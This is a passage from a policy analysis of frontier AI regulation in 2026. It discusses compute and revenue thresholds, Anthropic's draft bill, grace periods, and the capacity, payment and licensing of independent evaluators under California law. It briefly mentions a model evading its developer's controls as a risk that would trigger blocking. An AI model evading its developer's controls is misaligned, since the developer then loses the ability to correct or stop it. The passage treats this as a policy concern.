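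Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a larger weakness, which is that a rule for the biggest companies will miss many dangerous models if dangerous capabilities spread well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to this. They consider a combined rule, in which a model's compute triggers duties for the whole company, a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 became roughly that kind of law a few months later, with a revenue test added.

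### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, combines the two approaches in another way. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The company suggests a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models need less compute to train.

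Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so the lower threshold would probably put them back under rules that apply to each release. The proposal is therefore hard to dismiss as an attempt to escape regulation, though it would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

In October, a draft bill based on the framework leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. David Sacks said the bill would eventually apply to startups, but in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., he allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they covered only true frontier companies.

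If the draft kept the framework's size test, a startup would stay outside it until it was no longer small. Sacks still has a point about the compute figure. A run of 10^25 FLOP now costs only about $3 million, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the compute test would exclude few companies of that size that train their own models. Coverage would depend mostly on what counts as revenue from AI. If a software firm added AI features to all its products, most of its sales might count. A narrow definition of that revenue would answer Sacks's objection better than a higher compute figure, which would again miss models like Anthropic's.

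AI safety advocates attacked the same draft from the other side. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that advocates thought this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised changes.

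A bar this high guards against abrupt orders like the June suspension of Anthropic's models. It also creates a cliff in the government's powers, since officials who expected 40 deaths could not act under it. A graduated version might let them require extra monitoring at a lower level of risk and reserve the power to block for the worst cases.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and eleven others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies SB 53 should cover among the early choices that California has yet to settle and that will shape its approach for years. The report presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. That purpose favours broad coverage, because a regulator learns nothing from developers it doesn't cover, along with light duties, which would also keep the cliff small.

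### Grace periods

A grace period, such as the FRONTIER Act's 90 days, delays the duties without moving the threshold. Anthropic's framework would make independent evaluations compulsory six months after enactment.

A delay before the rules apply helps most with sudden shocks. If a jump in capability puts twelve models over a threshold in a month when evaluators can test only three, the delay spreads out their work. It also gives customers time to find a substitute, and they will probably switch on different dates.

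How much a compliance delay encourages gaming depends on how long models stay on the market. If a developer replaces its models every six months, a 90-day delay for each new model covers about half of the model's commercial life, and the developer may never build the systems needed to comply. A delay granted once to the company avoids this problem. Developers could also rush to release models before the duties begin.

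Delaying when duties take effect suits some of them much better than others. A company can reasonably take three months to hire an auditor or write a safety framework. But a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is as dangerous on the first day as on the ninetieth, so delaying its safeguards would give up the protection that the threshold exists to provide.

### Who would apply these rules?

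Officials can add up a company's spending with little technical skill, but they need a great deal to judge a rebuttal, set a margin or determine where the frontier is. Most of these designs therefore fail if no competent officials are available, and some fail without anyone noticing.

The Institute for Security and Technology found such a weakness in a proposed federal framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release it without the evaluation if the agency missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. In the earlier queue example, evaluators who test three models a month would finish nine of the twelve by the end of the third month, and if the deadline fell then, the other three would be released untested. A deadline protects developers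 from a slow agency, but here it would remove the safeguard during a capability jump, when it is most needed.

Private evaluators could add capacity, but the institute notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a private industry from scratch. Anthropic's framework also includes a role for government evaluators, which could eventually supplement or replace private ones.

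Private evaluation, like credit rating, raises the problem of who pays the evaluator. According to Bot Mutiny, the leaked draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But an evaluator that receives the same fee whatever it finds can still lose next year's contract. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026).

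Anthropic's framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their work and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least in high-stakes cases. If one evaluator in five were lenient, a developer free to choose could always hire that one, but random assignment would produce that match only a fifth of the time. A common fund could also pay evaluators, so that no single laboratory could threaten their income.

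California's SB 813, signed in 2026, creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The November recommendations would go further and make independent testing compulsory. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the state would license the auditors, could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise, and would consider assigning evaluations itself.

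Licensing could shield a few evaluators from competition, as the SEC's short list did for rating agencies. California could reduce that risk by making its licensing criteria public and requiring regular renewal. Having the state assign evaluators to laboratories would do more, because evaluators would then have no reason to compete for a laboratory's favour.

Other recommendations would change the thresholds or add new ones. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and report a wider range of incidents, which might close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The state could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. This would be less abrupt than the June order because the company could act first, provided officials can tell quickly whether its response has worked.

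The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and developers would have to disclose how much compute they spend on automating AI development. A cap on that compute would be a new threshold, measured across a company instead of a single model. Developers would have to decide whether an AI system that fixes a bug in training software counts, and they would again have a reason to choose the answer that kept them below the threshold.

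From 7 December, California legislators can introduce bills to carry out the recommendations. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with legislators on this from January. They also describe a revised FRONTIER Act, outlined on 19 November, that would set minimum federal rules instead of replacing state rules, as the July version would have done. This would let California try stricter designs, but it would also allow the states' matching thresholds to diverge.
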